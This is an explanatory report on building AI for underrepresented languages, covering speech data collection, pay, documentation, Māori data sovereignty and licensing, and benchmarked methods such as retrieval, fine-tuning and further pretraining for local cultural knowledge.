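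The speakers were younger than the team had planned. The team wanted each of five age groups to make up at least 15% of contributors, so at least 45% would have been 40 or over. Among contributors whose age it recorded, about 9% were over 40. In South Africa, where contributors had to pass identity and face checks, people aged 50 or over made only 1.5% of the recordings. Older speakers are likely to know expressions that younger people no longer use, so even a dataset with thousands of hours of speech can miss many of these expressions. At least 64% of all contributors had been to college or university, and only 2.6% had stopped at primary school.

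Choosing which dialects to record also excludes people. The Kenyan team favoured varieties common in formal media because more listeners understand them. All its Somali recordings are in the northern variety that serves as the written standard, and only 3% of its Maasai contributors spoke Samburu. A system advertised as supporting a language may then fail to recognise speech in its other dialects.

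### Prompts and quality checks

Contributors can read sentences aloud or speak freely in response to a question or picture. Recordings of read sentences are quicker to check, but they capture the language of whoever wrote the sentences. Spontaneous speech includes hesitation, local phrasing and switches between languages, so about three-quarters of the Kenyan recordings are spontaneous.

The wording of a prompt affects how much people say. Marivate and colleagues trained prompt writers to ask "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" rather than just "What is your favourite fruit?" Three-person teams wrote at least 2,000 prompts directly in each South African language. The Kenyan team wrote its prompts in English or Swahili and then translated them, which risks carrying over assumptions from the original.

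Asking people to describe pictures avoids some of that risk. WAXAL's contributors described images covering at least 50 topics. But a person recording a description of a photograph on a phone isn't greeting an elder, turning down an offer or teasing a friend, so even a large collection of such recordings may contain little of the politeness and humour that models misread.

Scripts taken from the web caused a different problem in South Africa. Some of the sentences were in English, and at least one speaker translated them into isiZulu while reading. When a model correctly transcribed the isiZulu, the scoring software marked it wrong because the reference text was in English. Native speakers need to compare the recording with the text, as well as check each separately.

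Quality checks on recordings mostly catch poor sound or delivery. In Kenya, reviewers rejected up to 5% of read recordings and 6% to 17% of free speech, depending on the language. Sound and delivery accounted for 99.9% of these rejections, with background noise alone accounting for 30.5%. These checks protect audio quality, but they can penalise people who live in crowded homes, and they don't show whether the recordings cover the community's knowledge well.

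### Pay and documentation

Speakers in Kenya earned 2,000 shillings, about $16, for each hour of recordings that passed review. In trials by Wanzare and colleagues, people read about 350 sentences per hour of raw audio, but an hour of approved speech took 800 to 1,000 sentences. At that pace, a reader would spend 2.3 to 2.9 hours recording for each paid hour and earn roughly $5.60 to $7 per hour of work. The team set the rates above Kenya's minimum wage, but speakers got nothing for recordings rejected because of street noise. At the stated rate, all the speakers together received about $48,000 for a dataset that any company can now use for free.

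Other projects offered recognition in place of money. SEA-VL made people co-authors once they had earned 200 points for submitting or checking images, and gave more points for countries where it expected few contributors. World Wide Dishes paid nobody, including reviewers, some of whom found the generated images distressing. Magomere and colleagues plan to pay people if the project grows. Unpaid work can attract people who care about a subject, but it favours those who can afford to work unpaid.

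A project also has to document its data so that other people know what they are using. Two common formats date from 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, in which the makers of any kind of dataset answer a set list of questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, whether people consented, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. The data statement, proposed by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, is for language data and records how the makers chose the material, which language variety it contains, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people spoke or wrote.

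A developer could learn from documentation that "Somali" in the Kenyan dataset means one dialect. But documentation can't restore information that nobody recorded, and the age of 39.5% of the Kenyan contributors is unknown. It can also contain mistakes. Wanzare and colleagues give the number of contributors as 4,777 in one place and 4,677 in another. Adding more detail can create a privacy risk, since a dialect, an age and a village may be enough to identify someone in a small community.

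### Data sovereignty and open licences

Most privacy law protects individuals, but data from one person can reveal something about a whole group. A family tree names relatives who never agreed to appear in it, and recordings of a few speakers may be enough to imitate a dialect. Data sovereignty is a community's right to decide how others collect, use and share data from or about it. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty* describes Indigenous peoples' data sovereignty as an inherent right connected to self-determination.

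The best-known summary is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The community should gain from the data and be able to govern how they are used, and those who work with the data should answer to the community and put its wellbeing first. The alliance meant CARE to complement the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), which are mainly about making research data easy to reuse.

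BIOSCI 738's *Respectful Handling of Data*, a university course page, lists principles of Māori data sovereignty that require free, prior and informed consent, and stronger governance where consent is less specific. The governance requirement suits AI because a speaker can't foresee every model that somebody might train on a recording. A committee that represents the community could judge new uses as they arise.

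Open release makes it hard for communities to control how their data is used. WAXAL and both African Next Voices datasets use the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material as long as they credit its makers. WAXAL's African partners own the data they collected, but ownership gives them little say over how others use it after release. A community that later objects to a use it hadn't thought of also has little say.

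Some projects add ethical conditions. The Kenyan team prohibits surveillance, discrimination and exploitation, and the South African team's statement restricts voice cloning. These conditions are probably not binding because, as Marivate and colleagues explain, the licence permits any use with credit and rules out additional legal restrictions. They chose it for its openness but acknowledge that it does little to protect local control or Indigenous knowledge.

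Marivate and colleagues point to two alternative licences. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License sets different terms for users in African or other developing countries than for users elsewhere, so a foreign company might have to share benefits when a local researcher wouldn't. The Esethu licence puts licensing income back into new data and local jobs. Both are meant to return benefits to the region without closing the data to everyone. Marivate and colleagues don't report how much money either has raised.

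There is also a good case for open data. Researchers in poorer countries often can't get access to restricted datasets, while a large company can afford lawyers and may have other data. Massey University's *AI speaks English* describes the work of Surangika Ranathunga, a Sri Lankan computer scientist who advocates sharing data, code and models. Her team is releasing more than 100,000 sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and Sri Lanka's government is considering using them to build its own translation system. Under a restrictive licence, users like the government would each have to negotiate access first.

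### Te Hiku Media and the Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media belongs to five tribes and has archived its broadcasts since 1990. In 2018 it ran a competition for recordings of people speaking Māori, offering $5,000 to the group that submitted the most. It approached dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, among other groups, and one educator, Te Mihinga Komen, recorded 4,000 phrases herself. Te Hiku collected 310 hours in ten days, according to *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022).

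The prize helped Te Hiku collect recordings, and so did trust. Te Hiku promised contributors that they would still own their audio and that it would act only as guardian, which Komen said was important to her. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that the recordings made it possible to build the first speech recognition system for Māori, which Te Hiku then used to transcribe its archive faster. This gave the community something it had wanted from the start.

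As the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, the word error rate fell from 27% to 10% on Te Hiku's own test. The team also switched to a newer kind of model, so the improvement can't all be credited to the extra data. Te Hiku refused to release one version that had a better score.

In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions of the transcription system spelled such words correctly, but the new one wrote *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, two unrelated words. Leoni and colleagues explain that the overall error rate had improved, but the language specialists considered this mistake unacceptable in a system for the tribes who pronounce words this way. The team suspected that adding 930 hours of English had caused the mistake. They largely fixed it with about 90 hours of regionally varied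 Māori and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages.

Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) License treats the holder of data as a guardian instead of an owner. It has several versions, and under the one for Te Hiku's transcription service, whoever submits data remains their guardian. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, describes the version for Papa Reo, a language service that other software can connect to. Users must sign a binding agreement not to use the service for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori text or speech, or to mine Māori data.

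Te Hiku defends these limits in Papa Reo's *papareo api* by arguing that most Indigenous people lack the money and equipment to profit from public data, so open access would mainly help outsiders, and Māori would be "colonised digitally". The argument is strongest where a company could use a community's recordings to sell the community its own language. It is weaker for a small Māori school or an independent researcher, who must also ask permission even though the licence is meant to help users like them.

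The licence binds only people who sign it, so Te Hiku can't use it to stop somebody else from copying Māori speech from a public website. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy, and that Indigenous peoples often can't enforce rights over knowledge they own together. Indigenous communities also attach Traditional Knowledge labels to material in public collections to show how people should treat it. The Passamaquoddy tribe, for example, has labelled recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels aren't legally enforceable, so they help mainly where users choose to respect them.

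Communities have firmer control over data they keep on their own equipment. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports on a network that will store data for Māori organisations independently of government. It has seven sites and room for 11 petabytes, according to NBR's *Māori data finds its fortress*. A government can still demand access through the courts, but a tribe no longer has to rely on a foreign cloud company to store its archive.

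Some projects release nothing. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has worked on a synthetic Māori voice. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that he wants the three tribes of the speaker, Katipa, to be its guardians, rather than his own university. A New Zealand company has donated hosting and computing power for a year. After that, someone will have to pay, so control over a model also depends on money. Te Hiku has had more support than most. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports that this includes $13 million from the government, and RNZ, the public broadcaster, says the funding runs for seven years from 2020.

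### Token participation, surveillance and the right to refuse

People can take part in a project without gaining influence over it. Magomere and colleagues acknowledge that participatory AI can extract valuable data from communities that have little say in how it is used. They discussed the purpose of World Wide Dishes with community members, but don't think discussion alone solves the problem. A more demanding test is whether the community can change or stop something the developers want to do. Te Hiku's language specialists had that power, and used it to hold back a model with a better score. African Next Voices paid speakers for their recordings and perhaps gave them a useful product, but Wanzare and colleagues describe no way for speakers to challenge a later use.

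Low pay is easier to fix, at least for the speakers. Doubling the Kenyan rate would have cost about $48,000 more, but it would not have given the speakers a share of any later profits. That would require a licence that charges commercial users.

Better data can also make vulnerable people easier to watch. A system that transcribes a farmer's question in Somali can also transcribe an intercepted phone call. When software can't process a language, its speakers have some accidental privacy, because an agency that wants to monitor them has to hire someone who understands it. For a persecuted people such as the Uyghurs, losing that protection could be worse than having no voice assistant. Licence terms may deter a company but are unlikely to stop a security service. If the risk is too high, a project may have to keep its recordings private or not make them.

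A community is entitled to refuse to take part in data collection without having to prove that it would cause harm. Refusing early matters because a project can delete a recording from its own files but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Deleting the recording also doesn't remove its influence from models already trained on it. It is less clear who can refuse for the whole community. Tribal leaders may reject a project that younger speakers want, and an individual may share a story that relatives consider private.

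Withholding data also has drawbacks for communities. Ranathunga warns that people will drift towards the languages that AI supports best, which could speed the decline of the others. This is a prediction, but people already encounter errors from systems built with too little data, such as the translation that turned antibiotics into insecticides in Tigrinya. Even if a community refuses to take part, a company can still train on whatever is already online, including poor machine translations, and release a system without the community's involvement.

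The balance between these arguments depends on the material. The case for sharing is strong for everyday health vocabulary, because a misunderstanding can injure someone and the words aren't secret. It is much weaker for genealogies, sacred songs or the voice of a particular elder. A community can decide separately for each kind of material. It could publish a set of medical phrases and keep its archive closed, with separate permission for each use.

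### The joint language commitment

In 2026 a coalition of funders, companies and research groups set a five-year goal in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. They want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in current models to be able to use AI in their own language and voice.

The page lists 61 partners, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and NVIDIA, as well as Masakhane, AI4Bharat, Data Science Nigeria and other organisations that work on local languages. It also lists UNICEF, the World Bank, Senegal's digital ministry and the British foreign office. It doesn't list Te Hiku Media or Meta, although Meta helped fund the South African recordings.

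The partners intend to speed up work in four areas over the first year:

- building shared language data under open licences
- tracking progress with benchmarks
- turning the data into models and applications that any developer can use
- reaching people safely, with protection for privacy, consent and data sovereignty

The commitment doesn't assign any partner a sum of money, a number of languages or a deadline, and it sets no penalty for doing nothing. The coalition promises to report on its progress but names no independent body to check the reports.

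The goal is also loosely defined. Being "able to use" AI in a language could mean getting reliable medical advice or just getting a reply. Because the target is a number of people, the coalition could make most of its progress in languages with tens of millions of speakers and do little for thousands of smaller ones. Publishing error rates for each language, with speakers judging the answers, would make both problems visible.

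The first and fourth areas may also conflict. The partners want to open non-proprietary data to every developer while respecting data sovereignty, but a community that exercises its sovereignty may decide against an open licence. The commitment doesn't cover this case. If funding goes only to projects that release their data openly, a community with Te Hiku's views would have to choose between funding and control of its recordings.

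## What improves a model: local training data, prompts and retrieval

Developers can bring the content of local text and recordings into a model's answers by retrieving documents when a question arrives or by training the model on them. They can also try to draw out what the model already knows with a better prompt. Prompting costs almost nothing, whereas pretraining a large model again costs millions of dollars.

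### Naming a culture or a persona

Every word in a prompt affects the probability of the words that follow, so naming a place should make answers associated with it more likely. In the everyday-knowledge competition that Ousidhoum and colleagues describe, stating the region was the most common strategy. One team also told its models to favour nationally prominent customs where regions differ. That suits a test in which the most common answer is correct, but it steers the model away from minority customs. The team averaged 93.1% on the multiple-choice questions, against 92.7% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. The team used different models, so this small gain may not come from the prompt.

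A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Uzor and colleagues tested ten personas on their multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture, combining five roles (including a teenage boy, a widowed woman and a professor) with two Igbo states.

| Model | No persona | Average of ten personas | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 70.2% | +10.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 93.3% | +1.6 |
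| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.2% | 98.3% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5% | 78.6% | −2.9 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% | −5.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.9% | 37.4% | −8.5 |

The right answers were the same for every persona, so an ideal model would have scored the same each time. We can infer little about culture from GPT-OSS 20B's lower scores, because the model often used up its word limit on internal reasoning and returned nothing. AfriqueQwen scored lower with all ten personas, while Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with all ten. Playing a professor helped Llama most, though playing a widowed woman still added about eight points. Uzor and colleagues suggest that the extra instruction made Llama answer more carefully, since a persona can't supply missing knowledge. A developer couldn't have predicted which models would improve, so they would have to test each one.

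### Asking in the local language

Writing the prompt in the local language can improve a model's answers more than naming the culture does, as the tests of *taarof* showed. This is probably because a prompt in Persian resembles the text from which the model learned the custom.

Whether asking questions in their original language helps depends heavily on the model. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, commercial models answered regional questions better in the original language, while most downloadable models did better in English.

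A service with a weaker model might therefore work in English and translate the answer back, as one team in the competition did. That team's system scored 53.0% on questions about the Basque Country in English and 54.6% after translation into Basque. But for Taiwan, its score fell from 51.2% in English to 29.2% in Mandarin. The scoring accepted only listed answers, so using a mainland Chinese word for a Taiwanese snack in the translation would have lost the point.

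### Retrieving local documents

Retrieval gives a model information that it never learned, or learned too poorly to recall. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

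Kartiyasa, Cao and Li (2026) tested this in *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding*, using 21,374 articles from 151 Indonesian journals. A language model extracted statements about Indonesian culture from the articles, producing about 102,000 short entries. For each test question, the model under test first wrote a made-up passage that might contain the answer. The software then searched for entries similar to that passage, because a passage resembles the entries more closely than a question does.

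Adding 20 entries from the journal collection to the prompt raised all seven models' accuracy on 2,429 questions about customs in 11 provinces, by 3.4 to 10.3 percentage points. The best model rose from 75.4% to 79.3% with the journals alone, which removed about a sixth of its errors, and to 81.4% when the collection also included Indonesian Wikipedia. Most of the benefit came from the articles themselves, since replacing the extracted statements with the articles' raw text lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 points and sometimes raised it.

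Both extra steps could cause problems in other settings. The extraction step was designed to keep widely accepted facts and drop individual scholars' opinions, but it could also drop a minority's account of its own customs. The search step relies on the model roughly understanding the question. A model that took "I have thrown away water" literally might write a passage about household water, and the search would miss an entry about labour.

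Retrieval can also make a model worse at questions it could already answer. Ousidhoum and colleagues report that one team's retrieval system improved results for Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes lowered them for the United Kingdom and the United States. The winning system for short answers combined retrieval with GPT-5.2 but only tied with the older GPT-4.1 using a simple prompt. Because the two used different models, the tie doesn't show what effect retrieval had.

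Retrieval can find only what is in the collection it searches. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, compare ordinary passages with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. They argue that a graph gives developers more control over what enters the prompt. But they build their graphs from Wikipedia articles on Latin America, so a custom that Wikipedia omits will also be missing from the graph.

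Retrieval gives a community more control over its data than training does. The documents stay in a separate database, so their guardians can correct or withdraw an entry and the next answer will reflect the change. If the model runs on a company's servers, though, the company still receives every passage that the software adds to a prompt.

### Fine-tuning on local examples

Developers fine-tune a trained model by adjusting its parameters (its internal numbers) to make it more likely to give the answers in a set of examples. A few thousand examples can change how a model responds but cover only a small part of what a community knows. Kartiyasa and colleagues chose retrieval partly because earlier research suggested it was better than fine-tuning for adding specialised knowledge.

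Zhang and colleagues compared five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic with the average of general models in the same language. When a model had a 50% chance of answering a culturally neutral question correctly in English, its chance in the local language was about 40% if it was adapted and 32% if it was general. For local questions with the same 50% chance in English, the figures were about 60% and 47%.

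The adapted Greek and Polish models gained more on local questions than better language skills would explain, which suggests that they had learned local facts. The adapted Persian and Arabic models showed no such extra gain. This comparison is weaker evidence than a test of one model before and after fine-tuning. Further pretraining may explain the gains in some of the adapted models, and because the figures are relative to English, a model whose English got worse would appear to have improved.

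### Further pretraining on local text

Developers can also continue pretraining a model on text in the languages they want it to handle better. The main risk is that the model loses older skills as its parameters change, so developers usually mix in some of the kinds of data it was trained on before.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 African languages in *AfriqueLLM*, using about 26 billion tokens and up to 64 high-end chips. The table shows the average results in African languages for Google's Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion parameters.

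| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Translation score | Maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further pretraining | 52.5 | 24.1% | 48.2% |
| After training on mostly African-language text | 65.8 | 23.8% | 46.7% |
| After adding code, maths and synthetic text | 66.2 | 30.9% | 48.5% |

The extra training made the model much better at translation but barely changed its score on the knowledge test. Web text in African languages covers a narrow range of subjects, and training on it without code or maths slightly lowered two of the scores. The knowledge test consists of translated MMLU questions, so it can't show whether the model learned anything about African cultures.

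Smaller models can gain more than larger ones. The four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 raised its translation score from 36.0 to 63.2, well above that of the larger model without the same treatment. This matters to clinics and schools that can't afford to run a larger model.

### Changing the balance of pretraining

A developer building a model from scratch can give small languages a larger share of the training data. Yu and colleagues did this in further pretraining with UniMax, a method that limits each large language to about a billion tokens and repeats the text of smaller ones several times. They used it in every data mixture they compared, so their results don't isolate its effect.

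The shortage of text limits how far rebalancing a large pretraining run can go. Yu and colleagues had 230 million tokens in Nyanja (Chichewa) and used them four times. In a pretraining run of ten trillion tokens, those four passes would be less than 0.01% of the total. In their much smaller further pretraining run, they made up almost 4%. Further pretraining can therefore give a small language far more weight than any realistic rebalancing of a large run.

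A clean test of rebalancing the languages in training data would pretrain the same model twice with different shares of each language, which is expensive. Comparing finished models is a poor substitute because they differ in much besides their balance of languages. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss model intended for languages worldwide, scored 38.5% on INCLUDE-2.0, against 54.5% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, but this isn't evidence against rebalancing.

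### Synthetic local data

When developers have used all the text available in a language, training on it again helps less each time, so some have models write more. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) describes 540 billion tokens that the Indian company Krutrim generated in ten Indian languages. Krutrim typically gave a model a web page and asked it to write something new from it, such as a textbook entry or a story in Tamil.

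About 70% of the text came from English pages, and another 10% was translated from English text that a model had written. Only 12% came from pages in Indian languages. The team also looked for Indian topics that the rest of the data covered poorly, searched the web for them and had models write about the results. This produced 130 million tokens, about 0.02% of the total. Some of the English pages were about India, but the dataset mostly adds general knowledge in Indian languages.

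To test whether synthetic text can replace web pages, Manoj and colleagues trained a small model on 15 billion tokens of Indian web text. They then trained one version on three more passes over the same text and another on synthetic text. On MILU, which tests Indian cultural knowledge, the two versions scored 23.5% and 23.6%, while random guessing would score about 25%. Manoj and colleagues conclude that synthetic data is a viable substitute when web text is scarce, but the model was too weak to show whether it had learned anything about India from either kind of text.

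Synthetic text can also spread errors. When one source article mentioned the government of Telangana, a mostly Telugu-speaking state, the model wrote in Telugu although the prompt specified Gujarati. Filters can catch text in the wrong language, but stereotypes are harder to remove. Manoj and colleagues measured how closely the Hindi text associated groups with flattering or insulting words, on a scale where 0 means no difference and values above 1 are high. Caste bias ranged from 0.56 to 1.09 and was highest in text written from personas. Religious bias reached 1.73 in how-to articles. In textbook-style text it was 1.14, lower than the 1.43 in the source web pages, so generation doesn't always make a stereotype worse.

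A factual error is more dangerous in a language with little other text. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate English documents, some of them about health, into 17 African languages. This produced 76 million tokens of Tigrinya, compared with 142 million from existing sources. If GPT-4.1 made a mistake like the one that turned antibiotics into insecticides, the mistake could recur throughout a third of the distinct Tigrinya text. There is no evidence that this happened, but a fluent reader should check medical terms before training begins.

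Adding those translations to the mixture of African-language text, code and maths raised the four-billion-parameter model's translation score by 0.9 points, but its general knowledge score fell by 0.2.

### Purpose-built models against general ones

AfriqueQwen 14B is a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 that Yu and colleagues trained further on African languages, including Igbo. In Uzor and colleagues' test, it did far better in Igbo than Llama 3.3, a general model five times its size, but its lead depended on the language of the instructions.

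| Language of instruction and question | AfriqueQwen 14B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Both in English | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Instruction in English, question in Igbo | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Both in Igbo | 74.4% | 46.1% |

Llama could answer questions in Igbo as long as the instructions were in English. AfriqueQwen's advantage therefore seems to be in following Igbo instructions, and both models gave almost no accurate explanations of Igbo culture. An Igbo speaker would still notice the difference, because she would normally write the whole message in Igbo. Uzor and colleagues didn't test the original Qwen 3, so it is unclear how much the African training contributed.

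INCLUDE-2.0 seems to point the other way. Aya Expanse 8B, which Cohere built to be multilingual, did worse than Gemma 3 4B, a general model half its size.

| Questions in the original language | Aya Expanse 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 39.8% | 49.6% |
| Region-conditional | 38.2% | 43.9% |
| Region-anchored | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| Region-embedded | 35.2% | 36.1% |
| All | 39.4% | 45.1% |

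Gemma's lead over Aya was largest on questions that need no local knowledge and almost vanished on region-embedded ones. When the questions were in English, its overall lead shrank from 5.7 points to 1.5, so Aya's main weakness was probably reading the languages. INCLUDE-2.0 covers 91 languages, while Cohere designed Aya Expanse for 23 and Google trained Gemma 3 on more than 140. The label "general" is misleading for Gemma because it covers more languages than Aya.

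Size can't explain either result, since the smaller model did better both times. Age doesn't explain Aya's score well either, because the Tiny Aya models came out in 2026 and scored only 35% to 37%. Answer format may contribute. INCLUDE-2.0 gives its instructions in English and requires a letter in a set format, so it wouldn't reward the skill that distinguished AfriqueQwen.

The two results are compatible if a purpose-built model helps mainly in the languages its developers trained it on. Commercial models can do better even in those languages. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored above 90% when everything was in Igbo, and commercial models averaged 70% to 80% on INCLUDE-2.0. A downloadable model still suits a clinic that wants to keep patients' messages on its own computers.

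### Whether general progress will close the gap

Recent models give some support to the view that local knowledge will improve as models become more capable overall. Accuracy on region-embedded questions rose from 46.9% with Gemma 3 27B to 57.0% with the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B, without anyone having to collect data for each of the 91 languages. Better reasoning also helps a model work out an unfamiliar phrase from its context.

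But accuracy improved even more on region-anchored questions, which cover widely documented facts, rising from 68.5% to 80.0%. The gap between region-anchored and region-embedded questions therefore grew slightly, from 21.6 to 23.0 points. Newer models don't always improve, since Qwen 3.5 27B did no better on region-embedded questions than the older Qwen 3 32B. Romanou and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that larger downloadable models have a smaller gap between English and other languages.

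The opposing view is that no model can learn what nobody has recorded. Suppose "I have thrown away water" could equally well mean that a woman's waters have broken or that she has urinated, and the training data would be the same whichever meaning was correct. Training would then produce the same model in both cases, so any answer it gave would be right in one and wrong in the other, however many parameters it had.

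This argument is sound but narrower than it first appears. A model may be able to work out an unfamiliar expression from a similar one in a related language, and knowing that a woman is 39 weeks pregnant is a strong clue to what she means. A good model could also ask her. Even when every model fails a question, the knowledge it tests may be recorded somewhere. The Ghanaian questions in INCLUDE-2.0 come from written exams, so those facts exist on paper, and digitising more Ghanaian books might be enough to teach them to models.

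As more people speak to AI systems, expressions that nobody used to write down will enter companies' records. Whether companies may train on them depends on consent, which some communities will refuse. Expressions that speakers are happy to share can be used without waiting for new training data. A Malawian midwife could list the phrases that women use for danger signs, and if the list were short, the health service could include all of it in every prompt. The model would then have the right entry even if it misread the message.
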